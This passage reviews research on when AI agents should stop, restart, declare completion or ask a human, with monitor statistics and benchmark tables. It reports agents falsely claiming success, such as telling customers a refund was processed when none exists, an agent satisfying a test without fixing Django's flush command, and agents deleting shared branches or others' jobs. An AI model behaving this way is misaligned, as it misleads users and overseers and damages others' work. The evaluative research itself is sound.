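Restarts did badly in *Continue or Restart?* (2026), which replayed coding runs under shared token limits and considered a restart after 20,000 tokens. Continuing matched or beat all but one of 224 restart configurations on both token use and tasks solved, and the exception gained 0.0033 percentage points. For SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while the typical restart policy solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. A restarted agent has to explore the codebase again with fewer tokens left.

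*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found a large benefit from restarting runs, but only with information that a live harness doesn't have. It measured how the chance of success changed during each run. In one run, the chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after a file search at step 6 turned the agent toward the wrong class. Restarting 30 such runs at well-chosen points, on average at step 7, succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points.

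A restart doesn't have to discard the earlier work. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small monitor to predict failure from an agent's recent thoughts, actions and results. After an alarm, a new run of the same agent starts with a fresh budget and no record of the old conversation. It can inspect the old edits and apply them if they look useful. With the monitor set to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, the published percentages for Qwen3.6-27B correspond to these counts, out of 500 runs on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

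| After an alarm | Failing runs rescued | Successful runs lost | Tasks solved | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| Restart from scratch | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the old edits on offer | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Restarting from scratch caused almost as many runs to fail as it rescued. Offering the new run the old edits helped most with false alarms, where the stopped agent had often already written a good fix. Wang and colleagues also let the old run finish its current round of edits before ending it, which reduced the share of wrongly stopped runs that were lost from 18.8% to 8.8%. The 5.2-point gain justifies the extra tokens only if a solved task is worth more than about eight times the cost of an average run.

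Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a general test for such responses. If an intervention rescues a share r of failing runs and breaks a share d of successful ones, it raises the number of successes only when the failure rate is above

d / (r + d)

The same formula applies to the runs that a monitor stops. Of the 194 stopped runs in the table, 59% would have failed. Restarting from scratch breaks even if 58% of the stopped runs would have failed, while restarting with the old edits breaks even at 23%. The accuracy an alarm needs therefore depends on what the harness does after stopping a run.

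In their experiments, Vasudev and colleagues undid the agent's latest action or warned it that it was likely to fail. Their failure predictor had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it rated a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success on research questions from 64% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. They helped only in a household simulation where agents nearly always failed. Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time there in a pilot, above the 82% break-even point for intervening, and the best intervention raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

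### Asking the agent

The simplest way to estimate p and C is to ask the agent. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could answer. They recorded each run without enforcing a budget. Then they replayed the history up to each turn to the same model, told it a budget and how much the run had used so far, and asked how much more the run would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. Because the questions came after the run, they didn't use up its tokens or change its course.

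The tasks were box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), research questions (Search-R1), bug fixes from SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse business (Warehouse) with limits on money, time and storage. Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so the researchers set cash targets and limits that half the runs met.

A model's success at a task was a poor predictor of how good its estimates were. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at judging whether a run could still succeed, and GPT-5.2 Instant gave the most accurate ranges. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation. They say it covers 20 combinations of model and task, but Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves 15. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to fairly strong.

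The optimism is much clearer. In all 20 combinations, models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. After using 60% of the budget, they still judged more than 70% of the runs that eventually failed to be feasible, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Other studies find the same bias. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. In the $40 example, a run with a 22% chance of success should be restarted, but a forecast of 77% would keep it going. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models lowered their forecasts as they worked on simulated physical tasks, but at the end they generally still overestimated how much they had completed.

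Because the models are so optimistic, an answer of "impossible" carries some weight. Lin and colleagues worked out what would happen if the harness ended each run at the first such answer:

| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs, all tasks | Tokens saved in failed runs, SWE-bench | Wrong "impossible" answers | Of those, in Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 19.5% | 183 | 176 |
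| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 63 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 45.2% | 76 | 69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 7.0% | 190 | 189 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 29.1% | 50 | 50 |

The reported loss is 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points of success, and the reported false-abort rate is 2.2% to 6.6%. That rate counts individual answers rather than runs, and the denominators appear to include answers about runs that failed anyway. The rule stops a run at the first "impossible", so it loses every successful run that contains at least one. Each Warehouse run had ten checks, so GPT-5.2's 176 wrong "impossible" answers must have fallen in at least 18 of its 64 successful runs. The rule would therefore have stopped at least 28% of those successful runs. The overall loss looks small because the other tasks had almost no false aborts.

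The SWE-bench results are more encouraging because no model gave a wrong "impossible" answer. But GPT-5.2 had only 37 successful runs there, and the researchers checked only a sample of turns. The savings also leave out the compute needed to ask the question, which a live harness would have to do on every turn of every run.

Training can fix part of the problem. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban puzzle was still solvable within budget from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training, fewer than half of its cost ranges contained the true figure. Estimators trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another. For C, a straight-line projection may do nearly as well as asking the agent. In Warehouse, the agents predicted storage use better than such a projection did, but they often did not predict spending better.

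### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may show that a run is failing before the agent's behavior does. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Doomed from the Start* using linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results to score how likely the run is to fail. They trained one probe for each of the first six rounds of interaction, using runs with known outcomes. After each round, a gate ends the run if its score is above a threshold.

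The study ran three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) 800 times each on TextCraft, a crafting game, and on the shopping tasks of WebShop. In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.86 after one round. Predictors based on the agent's visible behavior were barely better than guessing after one round and became useful only around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of the runs had already ended.

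An early gate can save more tokens, but a later one has better evidence. The researchers therefore searched 46,656 combinations of strictness across the six gates. They chose the one that saved the most tokens while keeping the required share of successful runs, plus a margin of two points. The table compares these combinations with the best single gate:

| Task and model | One gate, keeping 90% of successes | Six gates, keeping 90% | Six gates, keeping 95% |
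|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The percentages are shares of all generated tokens, including those in successful runs. The savings are large, but a 90% target allows the gates to stop one successful run in ten. Raising the target to 95% reduces the savings by between a quarter and a half.

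In a harder test on household chores, the gates saved 10.7% of Qwen-2.5-7B's tokens and 2.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's with a 95% target. Qwen3-1.7B, the weaker model, had few successful runs from which to set thresholds, so the gates let almost all of its runs continue.

### A guarantee for the whole run

A successful run has to pass every gate, so a guaranteed pass rate at each gate doesn't guarantee the same rate for the whole run. Suppose two gates each pass 98% of successful runs. If both stop the same 2%, 98% survive, but if they stop different runs, only 96% do. With six such gates, the share could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. The pass rates alone can't narrow that range, because they don't show how often the gates stop the same successful runs.

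Ruan and colleagues get around this by testing all the gates together. They fix every threshold, collect new runs that played no part in choosing them, and count how many successful runs survive all six gates. Suppose n successful runs all survive. If the true survival rate were only ρ, the chance of this happening would be ρⁿ. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

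ρⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

For ρ = 0.98, this gives 148.3, which rounds up to 149 successful runs. For ρ = 0.99, it gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299. An agent that succeeds half the time needs about twice as many attempts.

These minimums assume that the gate stops no successful runs in the test. If it stops even one, the requirement rises to 236 for 98% and 473 for 99%. By the same formula, GPT-5.2's 37 successful SWE-bench runs are too few to rule out a false-abort rate of almost 8%, even though none of them was aborted.

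The savings in the table rely on the two-point margin and don't come with this guarantee. The margin worked on average, but when the researchers repeated the whole procedure 20 times for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, up to four repeats fell below their target.

Even a certified guarantee covers only runs like the ones in the test. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) set its threshold using each successful run's highest score, which accounts for repeated checks, and allowed at most 5% false aborts. On GPT-5.6 Luna's runs, the false-abort rate was 1.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. Successful Pro runs were longer, with a median of 16 steps, compared with 13 on Verified, so they faced more checks. Their scores may also have been higher. *RESCUE* (2026) found a similar failure in a robot monitor, whose false-alarm rate was 26.5% against a target of 5%.

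### Reading only the transcript

*StopLoss* uses small language models to estimate the chance that a run will fail, without needing the agent's opinion or its activations. The models read the last three actions and results at step 5 and every third step after that. Liang and colleagues trained them on 4,867 coding tasks by labeling parts of each run with the run's final outcome.

Their break-even formula includes the cost of monitoring. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs lost. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of (1 − g + m) / (1 − r), which is below 1 only if

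g > m + r

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, with an AUC of 0.75 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified. Using it to decide when to stop those runs saved 16.0% of running costs but added 44.9% for monitoring, so each solved task cost 34.7% more. The small monitor cost about $0.0002 per check, and on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on the same benchmark it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% while keeping 99% of successes.

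That saving is less attractive in dollars. The 425 runs cost $28.44 without monitoring, and the monitor saved a net of about $1.55. It caught only 5% of the failing runs and stopped three successful ones, so it saved roughly 50 cents for each bug fix it lost. That isn't worthwhile for anyone who values a fix at more than 50 cents. On SWE-Bench Pro, the cost per solved task fell by 24.2% even though the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 successful runs. Cost per solved task is a reasonable measure when there are always more tasks to try, but it is misleading when each task matters.

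In one false abort on SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixing a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, repeatedly tried to recover its terminal. The monitor gave this behavior a failure score of 0.955, but the agent regained control and fixed the bug.

A run's length alone is a crude sign that it will fail, since failed runs tend to be longer. Wang and colleagues compared their monitor with a rule that looked only at the number of steps. With a 5% limit on false aborts, the monitor saved 20.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's tokens, compared with 11.4% for the step rule. The monitor also worked without retraining on Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, where it saved 16.0% of tokens and the step rule saved 12.0%.

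### Choosing a signal

The three sources of evidence require different access and preparation:

| Signal | Access needed | Preparation | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own estimate | Ability to prompt the agent | None | One call with the full history |
| Activations | The model's internal state | Labeled runs of the same model on similar tasks | Little computation, but unmeasured in live use |
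| Transcript, read by a small trained monitor | Actions and results | Thousands of labeled runs | About $0.0002 |
| Transcript, read by a general model | Actions and results | Some successful runs to set a threshold | $0.002 to $0.08 |

Users of closed models usually can't read activations, and how much it helps those who can is uncertain. In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, probes saved 41.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens on WebShop at the 95% target, compared with 9.9% for a predictor based on behavior. But that predictor used only simple features, such as the length of the agent's output and the number of earlier error messages. Unlike the monitors of Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, it didn't read the text. A fair comparison would test probes and text-reading monitors on the same runs.

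For an operator with no labeled runs, the agent's own report that a task is impossible is a reasonable starting signal, especially as a reason to look at the run more closely. The absence of such a report is little evidence that a run is going well, because agents don't report the problem until late in most runs that fail.

### Runs that last for hours

None of these stopping rules was tested on runs of several hours. The probes covered at most 20 rounds, and the coding monitors at most 100 steps. A short run can be bound to fail from the first round because the agent misread the task. An agent that works all day may also misread the task at the start, but it may instead make its decisive mistake at step 600, long after the last of six early gates.

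Each added gate is another chance to stop a good run. If each of 100 gates passes 98% of successful runs and their errors are independent, only 13% of successful runs survive. Each gate would have to pass 99.98% to keep 98% overall. Testing the whole set at the 98% level takes 149 successful runs, however many gates there are, but this is expensive when runs are long. At $50 a run and a 50% success rate, certifying the set at 98% costs about $15,000, and certifying it at 99% costs about $30,000. A new model or a different kind of task would require new runs.

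Many long tasks also have no single moment of success. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), agents spend hours improving a score, for example by running experiments and revising code. For such tasks, a stopping rule should compare the cost of continuing with the expected improvement, which depends on how likely the next gain is and how large it could be. A long stretch without progress makes a gain less likely soon, but a run far from the best possible score may still improve a lot. The study concludes that stopping whenever the score stalls loses the most potential improvement in those runs.

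The break-even calculations apply to a run of any length, but the published thresholds don't. An operator can use completed runs of the same kind to set new thresholds, as Kumar and colleagues did for their desktop tasks.

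## Recognizing that the work is finished

An agent can misjudge whether it has succeeded, and rules that stop failing runs don't help with this. It may fix a bug and keep working (overdue completion), or announce a fix that doesn't work (premature completion). Both errors result from the agent's own judgment, since its final message usually ends the run.

### Working past the goal

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of bug-fixing runs and later checked each version with hidden tests. If the first correct version appears at step F and the run ends at step S, the termination lag is S − F. These are the medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified:

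| Model | Steps after the first correct fix | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |

Across the settings analyzed in detail, agents spent 48% to 63% of the extra steps on verification. Some of that is sensible, because an agent can't see the hidden tests. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and never repaired it.

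A practical stopping rule has to rely on visible evidence, such as the agent's own tests. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding harness. After its first passing test, the agent ran 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of the runs, it ended up submitting the patch it already had. When the researchers asked at that first pass whether it wanted to submit, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, but 61% to 72% of the patches it chose to keep working on were already correct. An agent's belief that it has more to do is therefore weak evidence that the work is unfinished.

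Stopping when the same patch had passed the agent's tests twice cut costs by 22.8% in 386 new runs and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 point. The data could not rule out a loss of more than two points. The change in the share solved is

ΔQ = −r × u × δ

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch later, and δ is the net share of those changes that would have turned a failure into a success. The rule cost 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 in SWE-agent, mainly because u was 10% in the first and 40% in the second. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the share solved by 0.9 points.

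### Why a claim of success proves little

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. In a typical false success, the agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund, but the database contains none. Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs. The rate varied from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The rate was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the result, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap.

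These figures are shares of failures, not of success claims. The data contain 616 false successes and 8,146 real successes, so at least 7% of the success claims were false. If agents claimed success after the same share of failures on harder tasks, where they fail more often, their claims would be much less reliable.

A second model reading the transcript doesn't reliably detect false successes. No judge that Advani tested had an AUC above 0.65 at separating them from real successes, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns had an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the flags were wrong.

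Some agents also reach the goal but fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated houses and scored reaching the goal separately from reporting it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40% of episodes, but Doubao both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL ran out of steps without making a report in 201 of the 399 episodes where it had reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, falsely reported success in 69.9% of all episodes. An agent may also keep working despite claiming to be finished. In the refactoring study, agents made this claim and edited the code in the same turn.

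A passing test is better evidence that the work is finished than an agent's claim, but sometimes only slightly. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of those that ended with a failing one.

Even an official test can accept the wrong fix. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair Django's flush command, which forces out text waiting to be written. The agent instead made every write trigger a flush. The test passed because it only checked that a flush had happened at some point, but the command itself still did nothing.

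### Evidence-carrying termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes that an agent must prove it has finished before the harness accepts its claim. The method, called evidence-carrying termination, uses three records. A contract, which the agent can't change, lists the required answers, the evidence each one needs and the calculations allowed. A ledger holds a receipt for every tool call, including its result, whether it succeeded and what it covers. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that gives each answer, the receipts behind it and the calculation that connects them.

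Suppose an agent has to report how much a store's sales rose from March to April. Its certificate might give the answer as $1,200, cite the receipts for the two months and name subtraction as the calculation. A fixed program, not a language model, then makes these checks in order:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and matches the current ledger.
2. No receipts conflict, every required answer is present and there are no forbidden extras.
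3. Every cited receipt exists, and its call succeeded and passed validation.
4. The receipts cover the right store and months, and there are as many as the contract requires.
5. The contract allows the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation gives $1,200, within the permitted tolerance.

The run counts as complete only if all six checks pass. Otherwise the program returns "continue" with the reason. It also returns "continue" if it crashes. A failed check doesn't mean the agent is stuck, so a separate rule first looks for a way to recover.

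Liu tested the method on eight deliberate faults. In the sales example, they would look like this:

| Fault | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False completion | The agent says it is done but gives no answer | Check 2 |
| Irrelevant evidence | The receipt is for another store | Check 4 |
| Nested error | The call appears to work but returns an error message | Check 3 |
| Wrong scope | The receipt covers February instead of March | Check 4 |
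| Missing part | The task also asked for a percentage, which is missing | Check 2 |
| Altered value | The certificate says $2,100 | Check 6 |
| Forged reference | The cited receipt doesn't exist | Check 3 |
| Recoverable stagnation | The agent repeats a call when another would work | Recovery rule |

### How much the perfect score proves

The main test used 36 synthetic data-lookup and calculation tasks, each in one clean version and eight faulty ones:

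| Method | Faulty cases accepted, of 288 | Clean cases not accepted, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Agent's self-check | 252 | 0 |
| Existing critic | 252 | 0 |
| Critic model that reads the full run | 56 | 18 |
| Checker that knows the right answers | 144 | 0 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

The headline comparison, 0 against 252, is with the existing critic, which is a weak baseline because it settled every case with built-in shortcuts and never called a model. The critic that read the full run is a fairer comparison. It accepted far fewer faulty cases but also rejected half of the clean ones. The checker that had the right answers still accepted 144 faulty cases, presumably because the answers were correct and only the evidence was bad. An "unsafe" completion in this study is therefore an unsupported answer, which may still be right.

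The perfect score follows almost directly from the design, because the faults break the rules that the program enforces. Liu acknowledges that this favors the method. Without the check for required answers, the program accepted all 36 cases with a missing part, and without the recalculation it accepted all 36 altered values. Removing the check for failed calls or for missing receipts let nothing through, since other checks caught the same faults. The test is good evidence that the program works as intended and has some redundancy, but it doesn't measure how many naturally occurring errors the program would miss.

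A second experiment comes closer to real use. Agents worked on new tasks, starting once from a finished state and once from an unfinished one. From the unfinished state, evidence-carrying termination accepted none of 66 runs too early. The existing critic, inside a controller that could attempt one recovery, stopped 40 too early, and the full-run critic stopped 18. On tasks with three types of fault that were not in the first test, the controller stopped 6 of 18 runs too early, compared with 34 of 48 on the original types. The advantage of evidence-carrying termination over the controller was therefore about 33 percentage points on the new faults and 71 on the original ones. The new faults covered only six tasks and still violated the contract, so this is a limited test of unexpected errors.

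Rejecting a false claim also doesn't finish the work. The method completed 97 of 132 runs with proper support, compared with 92 for the controller. It didn't wrongly hold back any of the 66 runs in which the work was already finished at the start. This suggests that it completed about 31 of the 66 unfinished runs and that the other 35 ended without a supported answer. With the extra checking, the method used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

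The contract is the weakest point, because the program can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. In a case from *SWE-Shift*, an agent removed a programming interface that a collaborator had just added, and all 39 of the original tests still passed. With the date function, the agent could also cite genuine passes of tests A and B from different versions of the file, so the contract would have to require both passes on the current version.

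### Stopping when drafts settle

Many tasks, such as improving a written answer, have no contract to check. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, instead halts when new drafts stop changing. One model writes an answer, another criticizes it, and the writer revises. After each round, the harness converts the draft into a vector eₜ that represents its meaning and calculates its distance from the previous draft:

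dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

The loop halts if the critic approves, if the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or if a quality score from a judge model fails to rise. The paper describes the rule as requiring drafts to stop both changing and improving, but in its code either is enough. The loop also stops after six rounds regardless of these signals, and no setting can turn this limit off. Only this limit guarantees that the loop ends, because drafts may never settle.

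For one question, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the rule halted after the fourth draft. These are the results for 60 questions, compared with always running six rounds:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Distance only | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
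| Critic's approval only | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| All signals | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen afterward | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved tokens without a detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more. Revision didn't improve these short answers, so almost any early stop looked good. The critic's approval never ended a run early, and using all the signals used more tokens because the judge had to score every draft. The last row suggests better drafts often existed, though choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain.

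A draft can change very little between versions without having converged on a good answer. In the date example, switching between day first and month first changes only a few characters, so the vectors may be almost identical. The distance rule would then halt the agent after two switches and treat the function as settled, even though every version fails either test A or test B.

The rule can also miss the oscillation. Suppose the agent alternates between two versions that use different date libraries. If each draft is 0.3 away from the last, well above the threshold, only the six-round limit ends the loop. Comparing each draft with the one two rounds earlier would give a distance of zero and reveal the cycle.

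Language models do produce such cycles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The text began to alternate, with each version resembling the one two rounds before. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found no oscillation in repeated paraphrasing. The two results are compatible because Tacheny measured meaning, while Wang and colleagues measured wording, which can alternate while the meaning stays the same. In code, by contrast, behavior can change with hardly any change in the text.

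Drafts may also keep changing without settling or repeating. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its instructions. It kept replacing the vocabulary even when nothing had gone wrong, and had no way to detect that the revisions weren't improving its behavior. A loop like this needs a test of the behavior each draft produces.

### Training agents to know when they know enough

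*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge whether it has enough information to stop. In the medical version, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and the model decides after each answer whether to stop and request a diagnosis. The researchers looked for answers that raised the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50% and labeled the conversation up to that point "terminate". They then replaced the last question and answer with a less useful pair that pushed the success rate below 30%, and labeled that version "continue". GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the results.

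CaRT trains a model on pairs of conversations that have the same length but differ in one crucial piece of information, so the model can't rely on length to decide when to stop. Ordinary fine-tuning without the pairs made the model stop more often as conversations got longer, regardless of their content. The untrained model rarely stopped. CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than always asking a fixed number of questions equal to CaRT's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in its training data, but the fine-tuned and untrained models both did worse there than the fixed number of questions. A version for math problems, trained on shortened chains of reasoning, also gave more correct answers with fewer tokens.

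The value of the written reasons is less clear. On 102 test conversations, the model trained on pairs alone made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the full method and 56.7% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons helped the model form more general internal representations, but their evidence for this comes from about 30 conversations, and the margins of error overlap. In their other tests, adding reasons improved the results.

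Coding agents can also learn to stop. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to submit once the same patch had passed its tests twice. Over six training runs, this cut costs by 30% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.2 points, though the uncertainty was again too large to rule out a bigger loss. When they placed the stop labels at random earlier commands, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. In SWE-agent, labels based on hidden tests failed for a different reason, which was that the model could not learn to reproduce them from the run's history. In CaRT, the deciding fact is in the conversation, whereas a coding agent often has no visible evidence that separates a correct patch from one that merely passes the agent's own tests.

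## Asking a human for help

An agent sometimes needs information that it can't get by reading files or running tests. Taking more steps or restarting won't produce it, so the agent has to escalate, which means passing the decision to a human. It can fail by guessing when it should have asked, or by asking so often that people stop reading its questions.

### What only a person can settle

When two requirements of equal authority contradict each other, only someone responsible for them can choose. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), includes a database task that requires statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. A person may also have to supply missing information. In another task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in racing data, but nothing in the database defines "quick".

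An agent may also know how to do something without having the authority to do it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

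Repeated failure is a weaker reason to involve a person. *Just a Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (Chen and Chen, 2026) put a mediator model between an agent and an expert user. When the agent kept failing, stalled or was about to do something risky, the mediator described the problem to the expert and passed back brief advice. Claude Opus 4.7's average score on 34 tasks rose from 64.0% to 75.8% with 18 interventions in total, and three other agents gained 4.9 to 11.6 points. However, GPT-5.4 played both the mediator and the expert, so the gains may only mean that a stuck agent benefits from another model's advice, as agents did when LivePlan consulted a stronger model. It makes sense to try a new method, and consult a second model if one is available, before taking up a person's time.

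### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, tests whether agents notice gaps in their instructions and ask about them. It has 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which the agent turns a question into a database query. Annotators added three to five blockers to each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

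The answers exist only in a registry that the agent can't read. To get one, the agent must call the ask_human tool. A language model behind the tool compares the question with the registry and returns the answer if the question targets a blocker. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions get no answer, and a question about two blockers gets at most one answer.

The researchers excluded anything an experienced developer could guess, such as a default of three retries. They also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the answers but could usually solve with them. Most of the gaps appear only once work has started. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers with its usual tools but only 11% when it could see just the task description. A harness that allows questions only at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps.

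Ask-F1 combines two measures of an agent's questions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks a single relevant question has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that asks five questions, four of them relevant to different blockers, has an Ask-F1 of 80%.

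The next table gives pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three runs. "Full" means that the agent had all the answers from the start, and "must ask" means that it had to decide when to use the tool:

| Model | Database, full | Database, must ask | Coding, full | Coding, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
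| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 questions per task and resolved 23% of the blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 and resolved 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, resolving 61% of the blockers, and 54% of its questions were relevant.

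Part of the collapse comes from the scoring, since a single unresolved blocker fails the task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in only 14% of runs. An agent can therefore ask good questions and still have a pass rate near zero. A higher Ask-F1 also doesn't guarantee more solved tasks. On coding, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models, at 30%, but the highest pass rate, because irrelevant questions lower Ask-F1 without preventing a solution.

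Trinh and colleagues also say that Opus 4.6 detects uncertainty without acting on it. In one class of failures on database tasks, it recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in nine of 20 runs (45%), though it had no way to ask for help in those runs. When it had a tool for asking, it did the same in eight of 20, which is better evidence for the claim but still a small sample.

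### Training agents to ask

Reinforcement learning can teach agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The agent also received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about. Precision, recall and pass@3 all improved on 30 new tasks in each domain. Training on database tasks also improved questioning on coding tasks, and training on coding tasks improved it on database tasks.

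This reward encourages asking even when a question probably won't uncover a new blocker. In a task with four blockers, a question that uncovers a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and one that doesn't loses 0.1. If p is the chance of uncovering a new blocker, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. The transfer between domains supports that, but every task has at least three blockers, so the model could also have learned that something is always missing. Adding tasks with no blockers would help distinguish these explanations.

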